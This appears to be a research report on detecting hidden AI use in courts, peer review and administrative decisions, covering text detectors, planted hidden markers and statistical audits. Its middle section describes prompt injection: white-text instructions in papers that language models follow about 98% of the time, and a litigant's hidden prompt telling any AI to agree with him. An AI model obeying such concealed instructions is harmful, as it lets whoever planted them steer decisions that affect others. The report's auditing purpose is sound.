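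The paragraph results need more care, because a statement with a dozen paragraphs gives the classifier a dozen chances to make a mistake. The British rate also rose to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT was not released until 30 November that year. The false positive rate can evidently change by a percentage point as ministers write about different things. A change of that size is much too small to explain the jump from 8.1% in 2025 to 15.5% in early 2026, but it means that 15.5% can't be taken as the exact share of statements that contain AI writing.

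Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources. Pangram provided some of the study's funding. Scores were close to zero in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. China's internet regulator had the highest score. Pangram attributed an average of 13% of each of its documents to AI, though independent evidence of the detector's accuracy on Chinese text is limited. The White House science office showed no sign of AI writing, but the researchers had only five of its 2026 releases, too few to show much about the office's AI use.

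### Complaints in US federal courts

Shah and Levy tested complaints, the documents that start civil lawsuits. For each year from 2019 to 2026, they picked random days and random cases until they had 200 complaints, 1,600 in all, and ran them through Pangram. They counted a complaint if Pangram detected any AI writing in it.

Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. It flagged 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in the first months of 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, sampling error alone means the 2026 rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%, but the increase is far too large to be due to chance.

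The test on 800 older complaints partly answers Georgetown Law's objection that nobody had tested Pangram on legal text. Pangram rarely flags human-written complaints like these, but the test does not measure how many AI-written complaints it misses. Georgetown Law also worries about false flags on text by people who write English as a second language. The sample cannot rule these out, because it comes from an archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents, and it under-represents filings by people without lawyers. People without lawyers now bring a larger share of federal cases than before 2023, so the false positive rate may have changed.

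A second study found a similar rise without using a commercial detector. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) scored 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers on the uniformity of their sentence lengths, the variety of their vocabulary and their use of words typical of AI. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so only the increase counts as a sign of AI. Among complaints in free prose, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points, or by 10.3 with a stricter cut-off and 15.4 with a looser one. Neither method establishes that a particular person used AI.

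### Declared and estimated use in astronomy

Astronomy papers allow an unusually good comparison between the AI use that authors disclose and the use that their prose suggests. Saad and Ting analysed 207,111 papers from 2015 to mid-2026, counting 38 words that language models use disproportionately often, such as "delve" and "pivotal". They measured how often these words occur in astronomers' unaided writing, using papers from before 2020, and in AI-assisted writing, using 392 papers whose authors had declared AI use.

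The calculation uses a version of the mixture formula. By 2025 the 38 words were 2.6 times as common as before. If unassisted papers used the words at the old rate and assisted papers used them 3.6 times as often, about 60% of papers would have to be assisted. The full model also adjusts for each paper's length and subject and for earlier changes in vocabulary. It estimates that 54% of papers in 2025 were assisted, plus or minus 8 percentage points. Only 0.81% of that year's papers declared any AI use, or about one for every 66 that were probably AI-assisted.

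The margin of 8 points covers only statistical uncertainty. Nobody can observe how often astronomers would now write "pivotal" if ChatGPT had never existed, so the researchers had to assume a rate. Other reasonable assumptions raise the estimate to as much as 80%. The estimate also rises by 22 points if authors who declared AI use favor the marker words twice as heavily as those who used AI without declaring it. The estimate was at least 36% in every version, which would still mean about 44 assisted papers for each declared one.

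The researchers also tried their method on neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which should show no AI use. Without the declared papers to calibrate it, the model attributed 57% of papers to AI based on these words. An auditor of court judgments who has none with known AI involvement could make the same mistake, and a neutral-word test would reveal it.

The 54% estimate for astronomy includes papers that AI only polished, and nearly all the declared uses were for grammar, clarity or language editing. The marker words are also becoming a weaker signal. AI-assisted papers used them 3.5 times as often as unassisted ones in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. According to Gray, one reason is that authors abruptly stopped using some of the words in spring 2024, after news reports had identified them as signs of AI. A detector that worked well on judgments from 2023 may therefore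 miss much of the AI writing in judgments from 2026.

### How many flags are correct

The chance that a flagged document really is AI-written depends on how common AI writing is. Suppose a court has 10,000 documents and AI wrote 2% of them, or 200. A detector that catches 90% will flag 180 of these. It will also flag some of the other 9,800:

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
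|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 0.7% | 180 | 69 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 180 | 10 | 95% |

Even if a detector has a false positive rate of only 1%, more than a third of its flags could be wrong. If AI wrote only 0.5% of the documents, more than two-thirds would be wrong.

The middle row comes from Shah and Levy's older complaints. One flag in 800 suggests a false positive rate of about 0.1%, but a true rate of 0.7% could also produce that result by chance. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a court would have to run the detector on about 3,000 documents from before ChatGPT and get no flags.

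The same detector can still measure the court's overall AI use. At a 1% false positive rate it would flag 278 of the 10,000 documents, or 2.78%. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

This gives (2.78 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 2%, which is right. But the correction depends on accurate error rates. If the auditor believed the false positive rate was 1.5%, the answer would be 1.4%.

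Running a detector on many documents by one person and looking for any flag is particularly risky. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written documents, a judge who has written 300 opinions without AI can expect three false flags and has a 95% chance of at least one. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one is about one in four. These figures assume that errors fall at random, but a judge whose natural style resembles AI writing would get many more. An accuser could then present these errors as a pattern of AI use.

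### Templates, translation and other difficulties

None of these collections consisted of judgments or police reports. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite an informal test of US federal court opinions, posted online in March 2026, but give no figures from it. Error rates measured on complaints or ministers' statements may not apply to court orders, because official writing has several features that confuse detectors.

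Much of the text in official documents comes from templates. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of complaints with high AI-detector scores rose by 4.3 percentage points for those on standard court forms, compared with 13.9 for those in free prose. People who fill in forms may use AI less, but the fixed wording may also hide any AI text they add. An auditor should remove the standard text before running a detector.

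Even without a template, officials repeat phrases that their courts and agencies have used for decades. These phrases are highly predictable, so a method based on word probabilities may mistake them for AI writing. Pangram's result on the older complaints suggests that a good classifier can handle legal prose, but a cheaper detector may not be able to.

Judges also quote and paraphrase lawyers' filings. If AI helped to write nearly a fifth of complaints, some of that text will end up in judgments even when the judge never used a chatbot. An auditor can check for this by comparing a flagged passage with the filings in the case.

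Translation creates a similar problem in places with more than one official language, such as Quebec. A judge may write a decision in French and have software translate it. A detector that flags the English version may be correct that a machine chose the words, but the reasoning is still the judge's. Detectors are also scarcer for some languages. Suvanto and colleagues knew of no public detector trained specifically on Swedish.

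Light editing by AI makes it harder to classify a text as human or AI-written. A detector with only two labels still has to assign one of them to an order that a clerk wrote and a chatbot tidied up. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) suggests that courts should consider how much AI contributed and in what way, and that experts should try to reconstruct each contributor's part.

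Detectors have little text to analyze in short documents. Suvanto and colleagues ignored paragraphs of fewer than 30 words, and a letter like Ms Hale's might contain only two or three that are long enough.

Comparing a document with the author's earlier writing can help with some of these problems, because it accounts for individual habits. If a judge who has always written long, uneven sentences suddenly produces short, uniform ones, the cause may be AI, but it may also be a new law clerk, since clerks draft many American opinions and often stay for only a year or two. Police reports may also include a supervisor's edits. And people who read a lot of AI writing may pick up its vocabulary without using AI themselves, as Saad and Ting warn.

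### What a flag can justify

A flag is a reasonable basis for asking questions. An auditor whose detector flags a court order could ask for the drafts, find out who worked on the order and check its citations. Atkinson and O'Bryan similarly recommend using detector scores to decide which government sources deserve a closer look. Saad and Ting did not publish the probability that any individual paper was AI-assisted, because they designed their model to measure the whole field.

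If someone offers a detector's flag as evidence in court, the judge should ask how often the tool is wrong on that kind of document and that kind of writer. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* recommends that courts examine these error rates and any bias against groups such as non-native speakers, instead of accepting a general claim of accuracy.

Even a correct flag establishes only that AI probably produced some of the words, not that anyone relied on AI to make the decision. A detector might correctly flag Ms Hale's letter, but Mr Ortiz had already refused the loan when he asked a chatbot to write it.

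An investigator who looked only at the wording would also miss the software that did affect the outcome, because it left only a number and an amber flag in her file.

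## Planting hidden instructions to catch AI use

An AI-text detector can examine only the finished text. Someone who controls the documents a decision-maker reads can also plant a marker in them, which is a hidden instruction that leaves a trace in whatever an AI writes from those documents.

The best real-world test of planted markers so far comes from scientific peer review, where a conference's decision to accept a paper can help its author get a job or a grant. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers and had nearly 18,000 reviewers. Authors could require reviewers to use no AI, and about 11,000 reviewers worked under that policy. Nearly all had asked for it or said they would accept it, and the review website repeated the rule beside each paper. ICML also held reviewers responsible for the full content of their reviews. Few judges or loan officers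 have promised so clearly not to use AI, and auditors can rarely alter every document a judge or loan officer reads.

### How the method works

*Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that ICML used. It relies on the tendency of language models to follow instructions they find in a document, even if the user did not write them. The researchers hid instructions in papers and asked AI models to review them. One instruction told the model to begin its review with a citation containing a random surname and year. Others told it to include a rare technical term or to open with one of 1,200 phrases.

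The simplest way to hide an instruction is to put it in white text on a white page. The researchers also tried a custom font in which the letters on the screen differ from the letters in the file, so a person might read "human" where the software reads "model". With white text, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic included the invented citation in about 98.6% of their reviews. When the researchers had another AI paraphrase the reviews, at least 94% still contained the citation.

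ICML's organisers describe their version in Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two of the phrases at random.
3. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any AI to include both phrases in its review.
4. They searched the reviews of that paper for the two phrases.
5. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was merely mentioning it.

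A reviewer who uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases without realising they meant anything.

### The chance of a false flag

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2), so the chance that the organisers would draw any given pair for a paper was below one in ten billion.

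The chance of wrongly flagging a reviewer is higher, because a long review may contain several dictionary phrases by coincidence. If every review contained eight, each would have 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, any of which could match the paper's own. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the no-AI policy, the chance of at least one false match would be about 53,000 × 28 ÷ 14.4 billion, or 0.0001. Eight is only an illustration, but the organisers also calculated a 0.0001 chance of wrongly flagging at least one of these reviews.

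This calculation requires no assumption about how people write. If a review contains k of N possible markers, and the organisers choose one marker at random, the chance that they chose one of those k is k/N. They can count k before checking which marker they drew, and set aside any review where k is too high. This guarantees a limit on the false positive rate, which AI-text detectors don't offer.

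A small set of markers gives much less protection against false accusations. Rao and colleagues found that about 1.2% of reviews from two earlier conferences, which contained no planted markers, happened to begin with one of their 1,200 opening phrases. At that rate, about 636 of ICML's 53,000 reviews would begin with one by chance, each with a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching its own paper's marker. The organisers would have had about a 41% chance of making at least one false accusation.

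Even the figure of 0.0001 accounts only for coincidental matches. If a student secretly used a chatbot to draft a professor's review, the flag would correctly detect AI use but attribute it to the professor. A marker in Judge Neals's case files could have led to the same error, since his intern, not the judge, used ChatGPT.

### What ICML found

The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. That was about 1.5% of the reviews under the policy. Fifty-one of these people had more than half of their reviews flagged, and the organisers removed them from the reviewer pool.

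ICML requires some authors to review other papers in return for having their own considered. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing under this rule, and the organisers rejected the 497 papers they had submitted. The rejections also affected co-authors, who may not have known about the reviews. Some of the papers assigned to the 506 needed new reviewers.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, a flag meant only that the reviewer had used a language model at some point while composing the review, not that the review was poor or that AI had decided the score. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly moved some ICML papers from a policy that allowed limited AI help to the no-AI policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others. Reviewers in both groups broke the rules, so the comparison does not isolate AI's effect,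 but it gives no sign that the policy affected acceptance.

### Why the count is a minimum

The method catches reviewers who give the whole PDF to a chatbot and copy its answer with little editing. It misses reviewers who rewrite the answer, find and delete the hidden text, or type their own notes into the chatbot. The organisers' tests shortly before the deadline showed that most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time, so the method would have missed some careless users too. It was also publicly known for almost the entire review period.

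Kim and colleagues surveyed the conference's reviewers anonymously after reviewing had ended. Of 732 who said they had worked under the no-AI policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers the organisers had already caught, only about 5% of those under the policy. The respondents were a small and unusually diligent group, with holders of the conference's top reviewing award over-represented, but adjusting for that barely changed the result.

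The researchers also ran the AI-text detector Pangram on a sample of reviews. It classed only 52.2% of the reviews for no-AI papers as human-written. Some of the others may be false positives, and some may have only been polished with AI, although the policy banned that too.

An unflagged review is almost no evidence that the reviewer worked without AI. Under the other policy, reviewers could use AI to understand a paper and polish their own prose, and 91.5% of those who answered the survey said they had used it during the review process. The same search for planted phrases flagged only about 2.9% of their reviews. Most permitted uses would not leave a planted phrase in the review.

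Several survey respondents praised the markers but called them "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around them. The markers will probably become less effective, since criminals can use hidden instructions to hijack AI tools, which gives AI companies good reason to train their models to ignore such instructions.

### The dispute at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large machine-learning conference, planted hidden prompts in its papers later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that some reviewers found them and objected publicly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, wrote that such a trap presumes bad faith and damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called hidden prompts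 a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the bigger problems of peer review.

A more practical objection is that a reviewer may find the hidden text and blame the authors, as Auer did at first. He sometimes converts papers to Word files, which can make hidden text visible. When he found an instruction in the first of the eight papers he was reviewing, he assumed the authors were trying to cheat and rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding another instruction in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit.

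His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors plant prompts even though NeurIPS (2026) forbids it. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) reports that prompts aimed at AI reviewers have even appeared in published papers.

The organisers told The Transmitter that they could not discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. They said they were replying directly to reviewers who noticed a prompt and advising them not to penalise the paper. A reviewer who lowers a paper's score for apparent cheating without telling the organisers will not get that advice, and the innocent authors may never learn why their paper scored badly.

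Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, defended hidden prompts as "viable and feasible" and reported "overwhelming support" from researchers. He helped invent the method, so he is not a neutral judge of its popularity. ICML's results weaken the case for secrecy, since its organisers caught 506 people with a method that anyone could have read about. NeurIPS could have told all its reviewers that papers might contain markers, without revealing the phrases. This would probably have caught fewer people, but it would have protected authors from false suspicion and might have deterred some AI use.

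The phrases used at NeurIPS included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. Atito said she saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own. If the phrases were also the same, the organisers lost the protection against chance matches that a random draw for each paper gives, and a reviewer who habitually writes that way could match every time. The organisers have not published enough detail to show whether the phrases varied.

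Conferences have options besides markers. ICLR, a third machine-learning conference, required reviewers to disclose AI use. It ran detectors only to choose reviews for a closer look, and said it would act only if senior reviewers found concrete evidence, such as invented references. NeurIPS also planned an experiment in which reviewers could use a chatbot that the conference provided and that recorded every exchange. Both the reviewers and the papers' authors had to consent.

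### Hidden text in court filings

There seems to be no well-documented case of a planted marker exposing AI use by a court, an employer or a benefits office. In the closest examples, litigants hid instructions for their own benefit.

In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, filed a motion with tiny white text telling any AI model to agree with him, and the judge found it. At the hearing, according to the judge's account quoted in Techdirt, Elliott claimed to be "auditing" the court's AI systems. Some of his earlier motions had come back with the single word "DENIED", and he said he wanted to know whether anyone was reading them. He had also hidden messages in later filings and described these as a joke. The judge called his conduct "serious litigation abuse" and took away his right to file electronically. This is probably the first such sanction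 in the United States, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). A Brazilian labour court had already fined lawyers for a similar attempt.

Elliott's worry about unread motions was fair, but his instruction was a poor way to test it. A genuine marker would have asked for a harmless phrase without trying to influence the outcome. Even then, he would have learned nothing if the answer was again one word, because that would have left no room for the phrase.

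The type of marker also matters. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), an article on the Blog of the APA, suggests that a covert marker such as a made-up citation might be the most ethical defence against AI reviews. In a court filing, such a marker could be disastrous, because if a clerk used AI to draft an order, it could put an invented precedent into the order, the kind of error Judge Wingate's order was criticised for.

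### Who could plant markers elsewhere

ICML's organisers had made the rule, ran the process and had no stake in whether any particular paper succeeded. A litigant or job applicant has much less justification for planting hidden instructions. If a litigant hides even a harmless phrase in a filing, the judge and the court's software read different documents, and the other side cannot know the phrase is harmless until someone finds it. The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel has warned that the adversarial system is in trouble if one party can send the court's tool guidance that the judge never sees.

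A job applicant who hides a phrase in her CV also risks having it treated as cheating if the screening software detects it or a recruiter comes across it, as Auer did. If the phrase does appear in a rejection letter, it proves little unless she can show that she chose it at random from a long list beforehand. It also doesn't show that the employer concealed its use of AI if the employer had already disclosed it.

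The organisation that makes the decisions, or an auditor with its permission, could do this more safely. It should leave the original evidence untouched, put markers only in working copies, and keep a sealed record of which phrase went into which copy. Telling staff in advance that some files contain markers would address much of the objection about consent. Courts would need their judges' agreement, because secretly altering what judges read would interfere with their independence.

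Planting markers in working copies of real files still carries some risk for the person concerned, because an AI that detects the hidden text may warn the caseworker about fraud, and she may refuse the claim. Invented applicants avoid this risk, so markers would fit well into the "mystery shopping" audits that the ICO suggests. Rao and colleagues' method also works on documents other than papers. When they hid instructions in 52 grant proposals, a model included the invented citation in 89% of its reviews.

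But in many decisions, a marker would never appear in the output. If auditors had hidden a phrase in Ms Hale's payslips, the document software would still have returned only an income figure, and the scoring model only a score. The phrase would not have appeared in Mr Ortiz's letter either, because he gave the chatbot a line of his own notes, not her documents.

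## Finding AI's influence in the pattern of decisions

Even without text to examine, an auditor with hundreds of decisions like Ms Hale's can look for patterns that people deciding for themselves would be unlikely to produce.

### Telling a model's scores from a person's

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, introduced judgment detection, which looks for AI use in the scores and the items judged, without any written comments. The researchers point out that a reviewer who wants to hide AI use can write "N/A" in the comment box.

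They took human judgments from four collections: ratings of chatbot answers on five qualities, choices between two chatbot answers, peer reviewers' scores for machine-learning papers, and relevance scores for answers to search questions. They then collected judgments of the same kinds from 20 language models.

The J-Detector program uses the judge's scores along with measurements of the text being scored, including its length, vocabulary, readability, sentence structure and frequency of hedging. A separate language model then rates that text for style, wording and format, and on the qualities the original judge was scoring. These features help because language models tend to give long, complex or polished answers higher scores than people do. A high score for a long but mediocre answer is therefore weak evidence that a model gave it.

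J-Detector converts each judgment into a number z, which is higher the more the judgment looks like a model's. It then adds up the numbers for a group of k judgments from one source:

group score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ

Adding works because each number is in effect the logarithm of odds, and adding logarithms multiplies the odds. Suppose the judgments are independent and each is 1.5 times as likely to come from a model as from a person. Then four judgments together are about 5 times as likely to come from a model, and 16 are more than 650 times as likely.

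Li and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine two measures:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

P is the share of flags that are correct, and R is the share of AI judgments that the detector catches. If 90% of a detector's flags are correct and it catches 70% of AI judgments, it scores 79 out of 100. If half the judgments in a test come from AI, random guessing scores 50 and flagging everything scores 67.

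With groups of four judgments, J-Detector's average F1 was about 88. It scored almost 100 on the five-quality ratings but only 68 to 74, depending on the version, on choices between two answers. Several changes to the test made a large difference:

| Change | Collection | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 16 judgments instead of single ones | Choices between two answers | 63.9 | 85.0 |
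| One rating dimension instead of five | Peer review | 97.2 | 72.3 |
| Three possible scores instead of seven | Choices between two answers | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| Several models mixed together instead of one | Ratings of chatbot answers | 99.8 | 66.9 |

The last row is discouraging for anyone auditing a real office, where staff may use several chatbots. Li and colleagues also found that the models whose answers people liked best were the hardest to detect. The 20 models included GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the stronger models that people use now are probably even harder to detect.

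Li and colleagues' theoretical model suggests that AI's influence is hardest to detect in a single yes-or-no decision, though this is an inference, because they did not test such decisions. In the model, the evidence grows with the number of judgments, the number of dimensions and the logarithm of the number of possible scores. One set of five ratings from 0 to 4 gives 5 × ln 5, or about 8, while one loan refusal gives 1 × ln 2, or about 0.7. If people and models differ equally on both, an auditor would need about 12 yes-or-no decisions to get as much evidence as from one set of ratings.

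A good F1 score also does not make the detector safe to use against individuals. Where AI use is rare, most of its flags can be wrong, as with AI-text detectors.

The AI judgments in these tests came straight from the models, so the results show how well J-Detector detects judgments copied from a model, but not whether it would detect the influence on someone who reads a model's score and moves their own score partway towards it.

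### A jump at the cut-off

A different test, which economists call regression discontinuity, works for yes-or-no decisions if the software's score has a cut-off. Suppose a supplier's program marks job applicants as "recommended" if they score 70 or more out of 100. An applicant who scores 69 is much like one who scores 70, so recruiters who ignore the score have no reason to treat them differently. If the interview rate jumps at 70, the score is probably influencing some of the decisions.

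In an invented example, recruiters interview 24 of the 200 applicants just below the cut-off (12%) and 94 of the 200 just above it (47%). The gap is 35 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200 + 0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 200) = 0.042, or about 4.2 points

A gap of more than eight standard errors is far too large to be due to chance. The true gap probably lies between 27 and 43 points.

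Applicants above the line may be slightly better on average, which would account for a little of the gap. Researchers deal with this by fitting a separate line on each side of the cut-off:

interview rate = a + b × distance + c × above + d × above × distance

"Distance" is the applicant's score minus the cut-off, and "above" is 1 for applicants at or over the cut-off and 0 for the rest. The b and d terms account for the gradual rise in interview rates as scores increase, so c is the size of the jump.

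*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) applied this method to sentencing in Virginia. From 2002, court staff across the state calculated a risk score for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment. Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

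The Virginia study is a useful check on the method because nobody hid the scores. Judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for an alternative punishment, yet the jump was still visible. An auditor could therefore detect a tool's influence even in an office that often overrules it.

A jump can also have innocent causes, and an auditor needs to rule them out:

- Something else may change at the same score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a Kentucky bail tool and found that other relevant factors also changed at its cut-off. Those factors were already there before June 2011, when the state began to give judges recommendations, so Albright compared the jumps before and after that date. The recommendations still increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. An auditor can make the same comparison if the employer has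 records from before it switched the tool on.
- Someone may have adjusted the scores. The method usually relies on people being unable to control their own scores precisely, as *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) explains. If a recruiter re-enters a favourite's work history to lift her from 69 to 70, the two sides are no longer comparable. An auditor should look for scores piling up just above the line, and for sudden differences in age, experience or qualifications across it. Stevenson and Doleac relied mainly on the second check because Virginia's scores were lumpy, and they found no such differences.
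- People may be reacting to a round number in the file. Campbell (2023) found that Pennsylvania offenders were 3.5 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated if the court sentenced them just after their 20th birthday instead of just before it, and attributed this to unconscious bias. No algorithm was involved. If a hiring score gives extra points for ten years' experience, and recruiters happen to like the number ten, interviews could jump near the cut-off even if they never saw the score. Comparing applicants with equal experience would help to rule this out.
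- The software may have recalculated the score after the decision. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) discusses this problem in hospitals, where treatment after an alert can change a patient's later scores. An auditor of hiring should use the score that was on the recruiter's screen at the time.

If the supplier has ever moved the cut-off, the auditor can check whether the jump moved with it. If the jump did move, few innocent explanations would remain. Virginia raised its cut-off by three points in 2004, but Stevenson and Doleac found that the change affected too few defendants to evaluate.

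An employer may be relying on the score even if there is no jump at the supplier's cut-off. For example, a recruiter who works down a ranked list until she has enough candidates relies heavily on the score, but the cut-off doesn't affect her choices. The test also measures influence only near the cut-off, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes.

### Decisions faster than reading

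A decision made faster than anyone could read the file suggests that the reviewer only nominally signed off. Cigna's doctors allegedly averaged 1.2 seconds per decision. Auditors can also compare how long one person spends on different files. A careful reader usually spends longer on longer files, while someone who only clicks "approve" may spend the same few seconds on two pages as on forty. The manager in the ICO's recruitment example would probably spend minutes on green candidates and seconds on red ones.

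Short decision times are evidence that nobody read the file, but not that AI supplied the answer. An official might have applied a crude rule of her own, or she might have read a printed copy the day before. An auditor should ask about both before drawing a conclusion.

Average times are a poor sign of AI use because advice does not necessarily speed people up. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), sleep technologists labelling short stretches of overnight recordings took 1.9 seconds per stretch without recommendations and 2.0 seconds with them. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people making estimates took about 41 seconds with either an AI recommendation or no help, and about 57 seconds when they also received evidence to weigh.

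No published field study seems to have used decision times to uncover hidden AI use. The experiments suggest that this method would work only in extreme cases.

### The same mistakes

Two people who work independently will rarely make the same unusual mistake. Suppose two doctors separately assess the same 1,000 disability claims, and each gets 10% of them wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on about 10 claims. If an auditor finds 60 claims that both got wrong, the errors probably have a common cause.

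When several people make the same mistakes, the cause could be a shared AI tool, but it could also be the same training or a confusing form, and some claims are harder than others. The kind of mistake helps to tell these explanations apart. If six loan officers all recorded the lower income in files like Ms Hale's, where the software had missed a second job, the software would be the most likely cause, because although people overlook payslips too, six people are unlikely to overlook the same ones.

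Some evidence suggests that people and software make different mistakes. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), a study of people who label medical terms in clinical notes, reports that one existing program was about 48% accurate overall but only 24% accurate on medical procedures, while people's accuracy varied much less across types of term. A worker who did well on everything except procedures might therefore be relying on the software. The difference may be smaller with today's language models, which learn from human writing and could pick up human mistakes from it.

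Real software faults can serve the same purpose as the planted errors described earlier. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child-welfare workers whose tool had miscalculated some risk scores, and found that the workers did not always follow the tool.

### Running the model again

If an auditor suspects a particular model, she can run it on the same files and count how often its answers match the official's. Chess organisers have used this approach for years to catch players who secretly consult a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any human. They count how many of a player's moves match the engine's first choice and compare this with the number they would expect from someone of that strength:

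z = (matches − expected matches) ÷ √(np(1 − p))

Here n is the number of moves and p is the expected match rate. Suppose a player of a certain strength normally matches the engine on 55% of moves, or 165 out of 300. If he matches it on 195, z is about 3.5, and an honest player would do that well only about once in 4,000 tries.

The expected rate is much harder to establish for officials. The Dane County judges agreed with their risk software in 70% of the cases where they had not seen its scores, because many cases had an obvious answer. An auditor would need a similar baseline from people who definitely had no access to the model. The auditor would also have to allow for skill, since an excellent caseworker's decisions will often match an accurate model's output because both are right.

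Testing the same person repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely, as it does with AI-text detectors. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) proposes a running measure of evidence that avoids this problem. If a chess player is honest, the chance that the measure will ever reach 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks it.

Turk and Polson also show that a player can escape the usual test by using the engine only in difficult positions while keeping his total number of matches normal. They instead test whether his accuracy rises when the positions become hard, since an honest player's normally falls. In simulations, this test caught 98% of blatant cheats but almost none of the subtle ones. That gap is serious because a little well-timed help can have a disproportionate effect on results, according to research cited in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026). An official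 who asks a chatbot only about her hardest cases would be similarly hard to catch.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a rerun test for workers who answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether an online comment is toxic. The test scores workers on what their answers have in common beyond the model's answers. Workers who read the comments will disagree with the model about some of those it called toxic, and often about the same ones as each other. Workers who copied the model will show little of this shared disagreement, so they score close to zero.

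To test the method, the researchers replaced some workers in real datasets with simulated cheats. Some of these cheats copied GPT-4, while others answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. The method scored a randomly chosen real worker above a randomly chosen cheat 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 60% to 80% for simply counting how often workers agreed with each other. But some real workers scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had difficult questions or were also cheating.

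The method worked best when the researchers reran the same model that the cheats had used. It is less reliable at detecting people who form their own view and then blend it with the model's, which is probably how many professionals use AI. The method also requires several people to have answered the same questions. Most offices give each file to one person, so an auditor would have to ask other staff to decide a sample of files again without AI.

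### From a pattern to one person

These tests need different records and support different conclusions:

| Test | Data the auditor must obtain | What it can show about a group | What it can show about one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment detection | Scores, the material people were judging, and examples known to come from people and from models | Whether the scores look like a model's | Grounds for questions, if there are many detailed scores |
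| Threshold test | Scores at the time of decision, the cut-off and any changes to it, outcomes, and applicants' characteristics | How far the cut-off changes borderline outcomes | Whether one official responds to the cut-off, given enough cases |
| Decision times | When each person opened and decided each file, and the file's length | How often staff decide without reading | That an official did not read a particular file, if she had no other access to it |
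| Shared errors | Decisions, source documents and the software's output | That staff probably share a source of error | That she probably used the same source, if she repeats several unusual errors |
| Rerun | The files, the model version, its settings and prompts, and a baseline from people without AI | Whether staff agree with the model more than they should | Unusual agreement over many cases, but not why she decided any one of them |

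A shortage of cases is often the main obstacle to testing one person. Stevenson and Doleac estimated the jump separately for each Virginia judge and used the results to identify the half who seemed most responsive to the tool. That is a sensible way to choose whose work to examine, but estimates for individual judges can be very imprecise. If about half of borderline defendants go to prison, an auditor needs roughly 550 cases on each side of the cut-off for a 6-point jump to be twice its standard error, and few judges will have that many.

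Even a large jump leaves doubt about whether the AI changed the outcome for a particular person, as the Los Angeles chatbot results did. In the invented hiring example, about 70 of the 176 rejected applicants just below the cut-off (40%) missed an interview because of it, assuming that being above it never hurts anyone's chances. A rejected applicant who scored 69 could show that the software had probably influenced the employer's decisions, but it is more likely than not that she would have been rejected anyway.

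## Logs and drafts that show who wrote what

Comparing hundreds of decisions rarely reveals what happened in any one of them. A provenance log can, because it records what the software produced and what a person then changed. Police reports best illustrate what such a log should contain, because the best-known program for writing them originally kept no drafts.

### How Draft One works

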